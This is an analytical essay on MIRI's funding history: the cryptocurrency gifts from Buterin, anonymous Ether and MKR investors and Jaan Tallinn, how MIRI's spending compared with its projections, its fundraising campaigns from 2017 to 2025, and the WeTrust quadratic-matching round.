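MIRI's total contributions in 2018 were 12% lower than in 2017. All of the decline came from cryptocurrency, which fell by about $1.2 million, while other contributions rose from at most $3.4 million to about $3.9 million. The tax return lists $5.52 million in total contributions for 2018, somewhat more than MIRI's own review. Using that figure would lower cryptocurrency's share to about 21%.

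### The gifts of 2021

Buterin and one of the anonymous investors gave far more in 2021. MIRI announced both gifts that May in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*.

The anonymous investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens whose holders vote on how MakerDAO is run. MakerDAO is a project on the Ethereum network that issues a stablecoin, a currency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, about $5,196 each, and the donor became its largest supporter up to that time.

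The donor also allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5,592,829 available in 2025. The annual limit was more than a third of MIRI's 2021 spending. Selling the tokens had already protected MIRI from a fall in their price, and the limit made the gift more like a five-year grant.

The effect is visible in MIRI's accounts, which separate donor-restricted assets from those MIRI may use freely. The figures below come from the nonprofit database Intellispect for 2021, Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* for 2022, and MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) for the last two years. The middle column assumes that MIRI used its full allowance every year.

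| End of year | MKR money not yet available | All assets with donor restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.09 million | $13.97 million |
| 2022 | $10.59 million | $11.58 million |
| 2023 | $8.09 million | $9.01 million |
| 2024 | $5.59 million | $6.25 million |

The two columns fall together, staying $0.7 million to $1 million apart. The difference is presumably other restricted gifts. At the end of 2021 MIRI had net assets of $29.6 million, but 47% of that was restricted, so it could spend much less than its total reserves on short notice.

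Buterin's gift arrived the day before the announcement, and MIRI again called it a surprise. He sent 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159 at about $4,170 per coin. At the end of 2020, when Ether was near $740, the same coins would have been worth about $777,000, close to the value of his December 2017 gift. Most of the dollar difference between his two gifts therefore came from the rise in Ether's price over less than five months.

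MIRI was one of several recipients that month. According to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buterin also gave 13,292 ETH to GiveWell and 500 ETH to the Charter Cities Institute. At the same price per coin, GiveWell's share was worth about $55 million. MIRI received 7% of the Ether in these three gifts. Buterin also gave an Indian COVID relief fund about $1 billion in Shiba Inu, a currency he had received without asking for it.

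MIRI credits Buterin with $5,411,216 up to April 2026 in its list of top contributors, including any matching funds. His gifts of December 2017 and May 2021 make up all but about $269,000 of this. MIRI wrote in 2021 that he had given more than $1 million before the May 2021 gift of 1,050 ETH, so nearly all of the $269,000 must also predate that gift, and he has given MIRI little or nothing since.

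The two gifts of 2021 totaled $19.97 million, slightly more than all the contributions MIRI had received from 2015 to 2019, and made up 77% of its contributions for 2021. MIRI reported a net loss of $495,133 on asset sales that year. If the whole loss came from the donated tokens, their price fell by only 2% or 3% before MIRI sold them, a much smaller loss than MIRI had risked by holding XRP for months in 2014.

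### Which investor gave the MKR?

MIRI has published conflicting accounts of the donor's identity. Its 2021 announcement said that the donor of the MKR was the investor who had given $1.01 million in Ether in 2017. Its transparency page attributes the 2018 and 2021 gifts to one anonymous Ethereum investor and lists the 2017 investor as a different person. MIRI had published the same attribution by November 2024, in an earlier version of the page.

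The other evidence does not settle the matter. Both investors were outside the United States, so MIRI's remarks about their location fit either account. The order of names on the transparency page, roughly from largest contributor to smallest, also fits either account. The two earlier gifts differ by only about $10,000, and adding either one to the MKR gives $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million.

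MIRI wrote the 2021 announcement while it was dealing with the donor, and the announcement gives the exact amount of the earlier gift, which favors its account. But the transparency page is later and may correct a mistake in the announcement. In either case, one of the two investors later gave about fifteen times as much, and MIRI has recorded no further gift of comparable size from the other.

The current transparency page also lists a third anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2026. This is probably the donor who offered MIRI $2.9 million that January, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI wrote in the same post that cryptocurrency holders had given it substantial support in past boom years, and that a weak market in late 2025 might have reduced their giving. If the two donors are the same person, one of MIRI's largest cryptocurrency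 donors came forward just after that downturn.

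## How MIRI planned around the windfall and spent it

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, set a budget of $2.1 million to $2.5 million for the year, with $2.25 million as the most likely figure. MIRI spent less than that, mainly because the researchers on one of its research programmes left for other projects. When the large gifts arrived in December, MIRI needed staff more than money, and it used much of the windfall to find and keep them.

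MIRI had planned to grow to between 13 and 17 technical researchers, with a budget of $3 million to $4 million, and then probably stop (MIRI 2016). By December 2017 it expected to pass that size, because its new research involved more programming and it could hire good engineers more easily than mathematicians suited to its older, more abstract work.

### How MIRI set its targets

MIRI had set its earlier fundraising targets to maintain a one-year runway, meaning enough money on hand to cover a year of planned spending. In December 2017 it moved to a year and a half, citing its larger size.

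MIRI then had to guess how much donors would give before the start of 2019. It assumed that its current year-end campaign would bring in one-third of the total, because the next campaign would raise about as much and donations between the two would add the same amount again. It left surprise gifts out of the forecast. The version of the plan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the one-third assumption only to giving beyond Open Philanthropy's support (MIRI, 2017). Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made in October 2017, so MIRI could count on $1.25 million in 2018.

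These rules give a figure close to MIRI's middle target. MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Without new donations, its reserves and the 2018 installment from Open Philanthropy would leave it with about $2.6 million at the start of 2019, or about nine months of runway. A year and a half of runway required $5.25 million, so other donors had to give about $2.6 million more before 2019 began. A third of that is about $875,000, and MIRI set the target at $850,000.

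The other two targets follow from the same arithmetic. The table below starts from the $2.6 million and triples each campaign total. MIRI did not publish this calculation, so the last three columns are a reconstruction.

| Campaign total | Expected giving before 2019 | Reserves at the start of 2019 | 2019 budget with a 1.5-year runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $625,000 | $1.9 million | $4.5 million | $3.0 million |
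| $850,000 | $2.55 million | $5.2 million | $3.45 million |
| $1.25 million | $3.75 million | $6.4 million | $4.25 million |

If MIRI reached only its lowest fundraising target, it could afford only slightly more in 2019 than the $2.8 million it planned to spend in 2018, so it expected to slow or stop hiring. Reaching the highest target would give it about $750,000 more than its planned 2019 budget, minus whatever it spent on faster hiring in 2018.

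Tripling the campaign total is risky when a few large gifts make up most of it, because those donors may not give again. The campaign raised $2.5 million, so the forecast was $7.5 million before 2019. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $6.2 million over that period, and the campaign supplied 40% of that instead of a third. The next year-end campaign raised less than two fifths as much as this one, and the forecast would have been further off without another windfall of $1.02 million from the second anonymous Ether investor.

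### Spending against the projections

MIRI grew much faster than it had planned. The table below compares its projections with the spending it later reported and the tax-return figures that ProPublica lists. MIRI's own figures come from its fundraising posts and annual reviews, including *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI (2018) and MIRI (2019).

| Year | Projected spending, and date of projection | Spending MIRI reported | Expenses on the tax return |
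|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.25 million (April 2017); $1.9 million (December 2017) | just below $2.1 million | $2,123,167 |
| 2018 | $2.8 million (December 2017); $3.5 million (November 2018) | just over $3.75 million | $3,660,550 |
| 2019 | $3.5 million (December 2017); $4.8 million (November 2018) | about $6 million | $6,050,067 |

In 2018 MIRI spent about a third more than it had projected a year earlier. In 2019 it spent 73% more than its first projection for that year and 26% more than its second, exceeding the $5.5 million top of the second projection's range. MIRI later said that $6 million was in line with the higher end of estimates it had revised internally in early 2019.

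MIRI also underestimated its spending in years that were nearly over. Its December 2017 estimate for 2017 was about $200,000 too low, and its November 2018 estimate for 2018 was about $250,000 too low. Both times, it projected the next year's growth from that low figure.

MIRI's tax returns differ slightly from its own figures. The 2018 return lists about $90,000 less in expenses. MIRI explained that its formal accounts treat renovation as an asset that loses value over several years, whereas its own review counted the cost immediately. The balance sheet that Siviq reproduces shows this effect, with the value of MIRI's property and equipment rising by $137,303 during 2018. Because that increase exceeds the $90,000 gap, other differences must have partly offset it. One possibility is AI Impacts, a separate research group housed at MIRI, whose earmarked funding MIRI excluded from its own fundraising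 count.

### What the extra money bought in 2018

MIRI spent about $950,000 more in 2018 than it had projected. It listed recruitment as the largest use of the additional money, followed by its new office and then raises for existing staff.

MIRI spent part of the recruitment money on a new series of workshops, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, for programmers and computer scientists considering work on AI risk. It paid all the participants' expenses. It ran the first workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI did not publish the cost of the workshops, but its tax return lists $273,568 for conferences and meetings, which probably includes other events.

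MIRI spent about $170,000 on internships. It hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months each, at about $7,500 per intern per month. It said higher wages had attracted interns, especially engineers, whom it would otherwise have struggled to recruit. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two by the time it reviewed the year.

MIRI also attributed part of the higher spending to $54,000 in grants to two people retraining to work on AI safety. This money came from a $150,000 Open Philanthropy grant restricted to the retraining programme, not from the windfall.

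The office accounted for about $300,000. MIRI had few suitable choices in Berkeley, and the landlord of its preferred space wanted a tenant from 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in. The space was also too open for researchers who needed quiet, so MIRI paid to renovate it. MIRI wrote that it would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse with its original budget.

Some employees had asked for low salaries to keep MIRI's costs down and were earning well below market rates. MIRI decided that this sacrifice no longer made sense for an organization of its size. Executive director Nate Soares's pay rose from $70,000 in 2017 to $93,333 in 2018 and $128,290 in 2019, according to the tax returns.

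MIRI was also more willing to pay market salaries to new recruits. It cited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined in 2018, as an example. MIRI paid him $428,513 in 2019, more than three times Soares's pay and equal to a fifth of MIRI's total spending in 2017.

These choices broadly followed a plan MIRI had published before most of the money arrived. In December 2017 it had written that it would spend a very large increase in funding first on paid trial periods and wider recruitment. Once more money could no longer speed up hiring, it expected to start separate projects on AI risk. In 2018 it found enough uses for the money without starting such projects.

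### The hiring goal

MIRI wanted to add about ten research staff by the end of 2019. By November 2018 it had added two, and it still considered ten possible but ambitious. By the end of 2018 it had added three, and in its review of that year it lowered its forecast for the end of 2019 to between six and eight.

MIRI reported in December 2019 that it had added eight research staff, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. The ninth would bring the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. MIRI had therefore reached the top of its revised forecast and missed its original goal by two. If its count is net of departures, the team grew from 11 to 19 in two years, an increase of about 70%. MIRI slightly overstated this growth when it said in the same post that donors had helped it "double" the team.

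In November 2018, MIRI calculated that nearly all the uncertainty in its 2019 budget came from the number of researchers it would hire. It then spent more than the top of its budget range, even though it hired fewer than its goal of ten.

Higher pay, support staff and a larger office probably explain part of the difference. Wages on the tax returns nearly tripled, from $1.17 million in 2017 to $3.21 million in 2019, while the research team grew by about 70%. Some of the excess may also have been temporary, because MIRI moved offices in January 2019 and its projection left out the cost of moving.

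### Paying yearly costs from one-time gifts

Some of these expenses were easy to stop. MIRI could cancel a workshop or take fewer interns the next summer, and the office renovation was a one-time expense. But MIRI had to pay salaries and rent every year, and the donors who had made them affordable had not promised to give more.

MIRI spent $3.93 million more in 2019 than in 2017. The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 and 2018, at least $3.6 million in total, would have covered about eleven months of that increase. Open Philanthropy's grant was more dependable, but its yearly payment did not grow with the budget. The $1.25 million installment equaled 36% of the spending MIRI first planned for 2019, but only 21% of what it actually spent.

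Keeping the gifts as an endowment would have made little sense given MIRI's beliefs. In early 2017 its researchers had raised their estimate of the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, before 2035. Because MIRI might have less than two decades to solve the problem, it had good reason to spend early, even if it later had to shrink. Withdrawing 4% a year from an endowment of $3.6 million would have provided $144,000 annually, about a third of Kmett's pay in 2019.

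In its 2018 campaign, MIRI adopted a further safeguard, which was to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, so it set its main target at $500,000. A second target of $1.2 million would cover the top of its projected range, $5.5 million. This rule suits an organization with unpredictable income because it has the money before it makes commitments, but it only works if the budget is accurate. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, which was enough for the $4.8 million it had projected but almost $1 million less than it spent in 2019. MIRI had acknowledged that its projection made no allowance for its tendency to spend more when it raised more.

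MIRI covered the gap from its reserves. The table below shows its net assets at the end of each year divided by its spending in the following year, based on its tax returns. Net assets include equipment and some money that donors had restricted to particular purposes, so the true runway was slightly shorter.

| End of year | Net assets | Spending in the following year | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
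| 2016 | $3.10 million | $2.12 million | 18 months |
| 2017 | $7.65 million | $3.66 million | 25 months |
| 2018 | $8.91 million | $6.05 million | 18 months |
| 2019 | $8.62 million | $7.72 million | 13 months |

MIRI ended 2017 with more than the $6.3 million it planned to spend in total over 2018 and 2019. It spent $9.71 million in those two years but took in $10.47 million, and it ended 2019 with more money than it had at the end of 2017. Its runway still shrank because its monthly spending had risen so much. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* estimated that MIRI's reserves at the start of 2020 would last 1.2 to 1.4 years, which is consistent with the $6.8 million MIRI then expected to spend that year.

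If MIRI had spent the same amount without the cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 and 2018, it would have had about $5 million left at the end of 2019, enough to operate for eight months. It would presumably have hired more cautiously. The gifts therefore helped MIRI most as a reserve that let it offer people jobs before it knew who would fund those jobs in later years.

Investments also affected the reserve. In 2019 MIRI's expenses exceeded its revenue by $1.29 million, but its net assets fell by only $285,000. A rise in the value of its investments probably made up most of the difference, since tax returns leave gains on unsold securities out of revenue. The opposite had happened in 2018, when net assets rose by $789,000 less than the surplus on the return. MIRI had sold most of its coins, but it held $5.13 million in publicly traded securities at the end of 2018, so market prices still affected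 how long it could pay its staff.

### What the spending achieved

MIRI wrote in November 2018 that it had learned it could turn surprise funding into "(what look from our perspective like) very high-value actions". It added that it could not promise to do so again in 2019 if donors exceeded its targets.

The public record indicates that MIRI put the money to use quickly. It held the workshops, moved into the office and hired most of the researchers it wanted. One especially clear result of the internships was "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a 2019 paper about AI systems that develop goals different from those their designers trained them to pursue. Its lead author, Evan Hubinger, was a MIRI research intern. MIRI considered the paper one of its major publications that year and hired him. But MIRI would still have run a smaller internship programme without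 the extra money, and nobody can tell whether Hubinger would have been part of it.

The value of the research is much harder to judge because MIRI kept most of it private. In April 2017 it decided not to publish its exploratory work until at least late that year. It feared that some results might help others build general AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe, and it didn't want its researchers to have to weigh that danger with every new idea. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained its decision to share less of its research by default. Several donors later told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities.

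The published work allows only a partial check of MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's more mathematical research, predicted how much progress its public results would show in each of five areas in 2018, and later scored the results himself. Three areas fell short of his predictions and two matched them. MIRI warned against treating these scores as a measure of its overall progress, because more of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. The warning is reasonable, but outsiders have no better measure.

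In 2019 Soares described progress on the new research as steady but slower than expected. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him saying that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

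The failure of the research directions MIRI began in 2017 counts against its optimism in 2018, because it had expanded largely to speed them up. But it doesn't show that trying was a mistake. MIRI had warned donors in December 2017 that most experiments fail, and it gave up on the work partly because progress seemed too slow for the time it thought was left. Some researchers kept trying to rescue the project, some moved to new experiments, and others left MIRI. The departures also ended some of the salary commitments MIRI had made while expanding.

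## MIRI's fundraising after prices fell

MIRI's spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, while the amount raised by its year-end campaign fell by three quarters. The 2017 campaign raised more than MIRI spent that year, but the 2019 campaign raised enough for about five weeks of spending. Lower cryptocurrency prices explain nearly all of the drop from 2017 to 2018 but only a little of the further drop in 2019.

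### From $2.5 million to $952,000

According to MIRI, its 2018 campaign raised $951,817 in five weeks, almost twice the main target of $500,000. Nearly as many people gave as in 2017, but the total was 62% lower. The table below uses the cryptocurrency shares that MIRI published for each campaign, including the 66% in *Fundraising Success* (2018).

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 |
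| Donors counted | 358 | 348 | 259 |
| Average per donor | $7,000 | $2,700 | $2,300 |
| Cryptocurrency | $1.65 million | $57,000 | not published |
| Everything else | $0.85 million | $0.89 million | not published |

Between 2017 and 2018 the total fell by $1.55 million. Cryptocurrency gifts fell by $1.6 million, and everything else rose by about $40,000. Vitalik Buterin and Christian Calderon had given $1.13 million between them in December 2017, and their absence in 2018 accounts for almost three quarters of the drop.

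Ordinary giving was somewhat weaker than it appears in the table. MIRI counted the poker players' 2017 match of about $300,000 as cryptocurrency. In 2018 their new campaign, the Double Up Drive, matched $229,000, which is four times MIRI's cryptocurrency figure for that year, so MIRI must have counted this match as ordinary money. Excluding the poker players' money from both years, ordinary giving fell from $0.85 million to $0.67 million, and cryptocurrency accounts for about seven eighths of the drop in total giving instead of all of it.

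MIRI reported in its review of 2018 that it had 637 contributors that year, 16% fewer than in 2017. The number of new donors fell by 27%, while the number of returning donors kept growing.

Sponsors supplied about 37% of the 2018 campaign, or some $352,000. This included the $229,000 from the Double Up Drive and more than $62,000 from employers who matched their staff's gifts. On Giving Tuesday, a day of charity appeals in late November, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match gifts to charities, and the money ran out within 16 seconds. Eleven MIRI supporters gave in time to have $40,072 matched. Most of the remaining $21,000 or so probably came from an experiment with Ether.

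### The WeTrust matching round

WeTrust Spring was a website for giving cryptocurrency to charities. In October 2018 it offered to match all individual Ether donations, up to $100,000, until 27 November, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* (2018). Eighteen nonprofits took part, including MIRI, which described the round as the first use of a quadratic matching rule that Buterin had helped invent.

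An ordinary matching challenge adds the same amount to every dollar. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *Liberal Radicalism*, proposed taking the square root of each gift, adding up the roots and squaring the sum. If a project receives gifts c₁, c₂ and so on from N donors, its total funding, including the sponsor's money, is

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)²

If one person gives 4 ETH, the sponsor adds nothing, because the square of √4 is 4. If four people give 1 ETH each, the project receives 16 ETH, including 12 from the sponsor.

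The quadratic rule addresses a common problem with shared goods. People deciding how much to give to a park count their own enjoyment of it but not their neighbours', so the park gets too little. Under the rule, a donor's extra dollar raises the project's funding by the sum of the square roots of all contributions divided by the square root of the donor's own. A self-interested donor therefore stops giving when another dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √c_N) to them. These fractions add up to 1, so the last dollar of funding is worth one dollar to all the donors together, and the project receives the efficient amount. The proof assumes that the donors act independently.

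MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts totalling 147.751 ETH. The Lupus Foundation, in second place, received 22 totalling 23.851 ETH. WeTrust's figures do not include the size of each gift, but if a charity's gifts were all equal, the formula would simplify to the number of gifts multiplied by their total.

| | MIRI | Lupus Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gifts | 64 | 22 |
| Total given | 147.751 ETH | 23.851 ETH |
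| Average gift | 2.31 ETH | 1.08 ETH |
| Sum of the square roots | 97.24 | 22.91 |
| Square of that sum | 9,456 | 525 |
| Share of the two squares | 94.7% | 5.3% |

MIRI had 2.9 times as many gifts and 6.2 times as much money. The rule multiplies these advantages, for a ratio of 18 to 1, which would give MIRI 94.7% of the matching money. MIRI actually received over 91%. The difference is about what one would expect from the other sixteen charities, which would have needed a combined score of around 400 to account for it.

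Equal gifts produce the highest possible score for a given total, so MIRI's true score was probably lower. But MIRI would still have led if the gifts were unequal. If one supporter had given 100 ETH and the other 63 had shared the rest equally, its score would have been 4,205, still 89% of the total for the two charities. Even a match proportional to the money given would have awarded MIRI 86% of what the two received.

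Taken literally, the formula would have entitled MIRI to 9,456 ETH, worth more than $1.2 million even at the low price of late 2018. Buterin and colleagues therefore suggested a version for sponsors with a fixed budget:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √c_N)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + c_N)

The sponsor lowers α until the money is sufficient. At α = 0 there is no match at all.

WeTrust evidently scaled its match down too, though MIRI did not publish the exact formula. Some of MIRI's supporters tried to work it out, wanting to know how other people's large donations could produce a 450% match for the minimum gift of 0.1 ETH. Large gifts can raise the match for small ones because squaring the sum adds a term, 2√(ab), for every pair of gifts a and b. For gifts of 0.1 ETH and 10 ETH, that term adds 2 ETH to the score, twenty times the size of the small gift.

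This feature also makes the rule easy to exploit. Someone who splits 1 ETH into ten gifts of 0.1 ETH from ten accounts raises the score from 1 to 10, so a sponsor has to check that the donors are different people. Buterin and colleagues considered such fraud, along with collusion between donors, the central weakness of their proposal. Collusion in their sense can be honest. Supporters who encourage their friends to add small gifts can win a larger share than equally generous strangers. MIRI's donors were well placed to do this because they belonged to a close community and studied the formula carefully.

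They were competing for very little money. MIRI received Ether worth just over $31,000 from the whole event, including its supporters' gifts. If WeTrust's pool equalled the donations, as its offer of a 100% match suggests, MIRI's share was at least 156 ETH, or about half of the $31,000. The match was therefore probably worth between $16,000 and $21,000, enough to run MIRI for about two days. The 147.751 ETH that supporters gave would alone have been worth about $183,000 in January 2018.

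### Why the 2019 campaign missed its target

MIRI asked for $1 million in December 2019 and raised $601,120. It counted 259 donors, but that figure treats all anonymous donors as one, and more people than usual gave anonymously. In its review of the campaign, MIRI listed eight possible causes of the shortfall and said it did not know how much each had contributed. Some of these can be tested against MIRI's published figures.

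The loss of matching money had the largest measurable effect. MIRI took part in three public matching campaigns in 2018 but only one in 2019, and it suggested that this made giving less attractive to some supporters. Losing the sponsors also lowered the campaign total directly, because the totals include sponsors' money. Facebook's remaining match brought in $45,915, about $6,000 more than the year before. Without the Double Up Drive and WeTrust, MIRI received roughly $240,000 less from public matches, just over two thirds of the $351,000 drop.

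Supporters' own giving fell by between 7% and 18% from 2018 to 2019, while the total fell by 37%. Excluding all matches, supporters gave about $600,000 in 2018 and at most $555,000 in 2019, or about $493,000 if employers matched as much as in 2018.

MIRI also pointed out that each campaign depends heavily on between one and four large donors, many of whom give only once or sporadically. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two donors gave more than $50,000. The campaign ended $398,880 short of its target, a gap only slightly larger than Calderon's single gift in 2017. This explanation overlaps with the loss of matching funds, because the match sponsors were large donors themselves. MIRI thanked two poker players, Aaron Merchak and Martin Crowley, for funding its $229,000 match in 2018.

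Some donors told MIRI they were waiting for a better Ether price before giving again. Their waiting can't explain much of the drop from 2018, because cryptocurrency brought in only $57,000 that year, and losing all of it would account for just 16% of the drop. Ether was also near $130 at the end of both years. The waiting does help explain why the campaign stayed so far below its 2017 level, and a few of these donors could have closed the gap to the target.

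Earlier in 2019, MIRI had thought cryptocurrency gifts might recover if prices continued to rise. Bitcoin recovered somewhat that year, but MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donors had mostly given Ether.

Donors who kept their coins profited from waiting. A holding of 100 ETH was worth about $13,000 at the end of 2019, $74,000 a year later and $417,000 in May 2021. But MIRI needed to pay its researchers in the meantime, and nobody could be sure the price would recover. MIRI had generally advised supporters to give sooner rather than later, and it thought this advice might have moved some donations from 2019 to 2017 and 2018.

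MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private is a more plausible cause of a decline in 2019 than the Ether price, at least judging by the timing. MIRI (2018) listed the policy among its recent announcements when it opened that year's campaign, so donors had seen a full year of it by December 2019. According to MIRI, a review of the year's alignment research prominently raised the same concerns as its dissatisfied donors. No figures show how much money MIRI lost because of the policy. Open Philanthropy still recommended a grant of $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019.

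The change in US tax law is a weaker explanation, because the new rules already applied during the 2018 campaign. They could still have reduced giving in 2019 if donors had made both years' gifts in 2018 to exceed the higher standard deduction. MIRI considered running future campaigns across the new year so that donors could choose which tax year to give in.

The other explanations are hard to test. Some supporters had taken well-paid jobs so they could donate, and later moved to direct work on the problems they cared about. Others may have thought that extra money would do less good because MIRI had grown. A $10,000 gift covered 41 hours of MIRI's spending in 2017 but less than 15 hours in 2019. Both changes probably happened gradually, so they are unlikely to explain much of a sudden drop.

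### The deficit and the reserves

MIRI had a surplus of $2.05 million in 2018 and a deficit of $1,293,302 in 2019, according to tax figures from ProPublica. Spending rose by $2.39 million, which accounted for more than 70% of the change, and revenue fell by $950,000. If the December campaign had reached its $1 million target, MIRI would still have had a deficit of almost $900,000.

MIRI's cryptocurrency donations fell more outside the campaign than they could have fallen within it. In 2018, the second anonymous Ether investor gave MIRI $1.02 million. MIRI's list of its largest contributors shows no comparable cryptocurrency gift for 2019. That one gift was slightly larger than the entire $970,000 fall in contributions.

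Contributions to MIRI from donors other than Open Philanthropy fell more steeply than the total. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.4 million in 2018. If it paid half of its new grant in 2019, along with the last $1.25 million of its 2017 grant, it gave about $2.6 million that year. Contributions from everyone else would then have fallen by about half, from $4.1 million to $2 million.

MIRI's reserves kept the shortfall from becoming an emergency. In its appeal, MIRI had calculated that raising $1 million would leave it with enough cash for 1.25 to 1.5 years. It began 2020 with enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years. At its planned budget, missing the target shortened its runway by about three weeks.

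### Six years without a campaign

MIRI announced a fundraiser for the end of 2020 but then called it off, according to its *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Its main research programme had failed, and it wanted firmer plans before asking for money. It also had enough money to wait. By December, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process through which Jaan Tallinn directs much of his giving, and about $1.1 million from other contributors. It ended the year with a surplus of $124,200, despite spending a record $7.7 million.

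The next cryptocurrency boom made a fundraising campaign unnecessary. The two gifts of 2021 brought in almost $20 million, which allowed MIRI to spend $18.7 million from 2022 to 2024 while taking in $5.3 million. The $13.4 million difference is about two thirds of those gifts.

MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024, its first since 2019, but dropped that plan too. MIRI (2024) explained that it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had invested most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, which had done well that year, and had spent less than it expected.

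### The 2025 campaign and the gifts of early 2026

When MIRI next asked the public for money, in December 2025, it had scaled back its technical research and was working mainly to warn policymakers and the public about smarter-than-human AI. It did not know how many of its earlier donors would support this work. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million, with SFF matching the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar.

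Donors gave $1,802,437, enough to secure the whole match, and the campaign reached $3.4 million, or 57% of its target. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors supplied 62% of the money. The result was in doubt until late in the month, with less than 30% of the donations arriving before 25 December and almost a third on the last day.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser the strongest fundraising outcome in its history. That is true if matching funds count, since the total was 36% higher than in 2017. Excluding matching funds, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017, more than in 2025.

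MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, however, record only $118,510 in donated cryptocurrency. Even if all of it arrived during the campaign, it made up less than 7% of what donors gave. The accounts may not count coins that donors or intermediaries sold before passing on the money, but if the figure is close to complete, MIRI raised about twice as much ordinary money as in the 2017 campaign.

MIRI itself had little to lose from the weak cryptocurrency market of late 2025. At the end of that year it held $196,385 in cryptocurrency, less than 2% of its financial assets. Nearly all of this was in lumens, the currency of Jed McCaleb's Stellar network. The accounts do not list who donated the lumens.

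In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the campaign's goal. The donor was probably the new Ether investor on MIRI's list of its largest contributors. Soon afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

MIRI had about $12 million available at the end of 2025, enough for 19 months at that year's rate of spending. The accounts record only $2.3 million in contributions and grants for the year, so they probably leave out most of SFF's match. With the match and the two new gifts, MIRI had roughly $26.5 million, enough for about three and a half years.

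## Jaan Tallinn's cryptocurrency holdings and his grants

Most of MIRI's cryptocurrency donors gave once or twice, usually during a boom. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn reported giving about $144 million from 2020 to 2024, with the amount rising each year through a boom and a crash. In 2020 he promised to give a minimum amount each year, tied to the price of Ether. His money reached many AI risk organizations besides MIRI, at first mainly through BERI and later through SFF.

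### From Skype to cryptocurrency

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa before he helped build Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion. He invested his share in technology startups. He was giving to MIRI years before the 2017 cryptocurrency boom, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The earliest dated evidence of his large cryptocurrency holdings comes from the winter of 2017–18, so cryptocurrency probably gave an existing donor more to spend.

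Tallinn told Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that by November 2020 he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He did not give an amount, and Kahn does not report when he bought the coins or what he paid. Tallinn said that selling them would have incurred capital gains tax and left him with less to give, so they must have been worth more than he paid for them.

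The usual figure for Tallinn's wealth, $900 million, is an estimate that another business publication made in 2019. It does not separate cryptocurrency from his other investments, and it could have gone out of date quickly, since the price of Ether rose more than fivefold in 2020. Longterm Wiki still puts his fortune at about $900 million, probably repeating the 2019 estimate.

Tallinn explained his tax reasoning in connection with a gift to Faculty, a London AI company in which his investment firm owned just under 9%. According to Faculty's accounts, he gave it 350 Ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. The money funded research on making current AI systems fairer and easier to understand, which Tallinn thought might also make more powerful systems safer.

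Faculty kept most of the coins. At the end of 2019, 350 Ether would have sold for about $46,000. At the end of 2020, 50 bitcoins were worth about $1.45 million. Faculty's accountants had to write the coins down if their price fell but could not write them up if it rose.

### The loan to Alameda Research

Tallinn's largest documented transfer of Ether was a loan to Alameda Research, a new cryptocurrency trading firm run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He lent $110 million worth, according to documents and people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022). At the January 2018 price of about $1,240, that would have been about 89,000 Ether. Luke Ding, a currency trader turned philanthropist, lent another $6 million that month.

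The loans carried 43% interest. If that was an annual rate, Tallinn's loan earned about $3.9 million a month, slightly more than MIRI spent in all of 2018.

Alameda lost $2.5 million converting the Ether it had borrowed from Tallinn to cash, because the price fell during the sales and the firm had not hedged properly, according to Semafor's *Alameda Research lost money in its early days*. If Alameda had owed Tallinn a fixed number of coins, it would have gained from that fall. It therefore probably owed him a fixed number of dollars, which would have protected this part of his fortune from the falling market during the loan.

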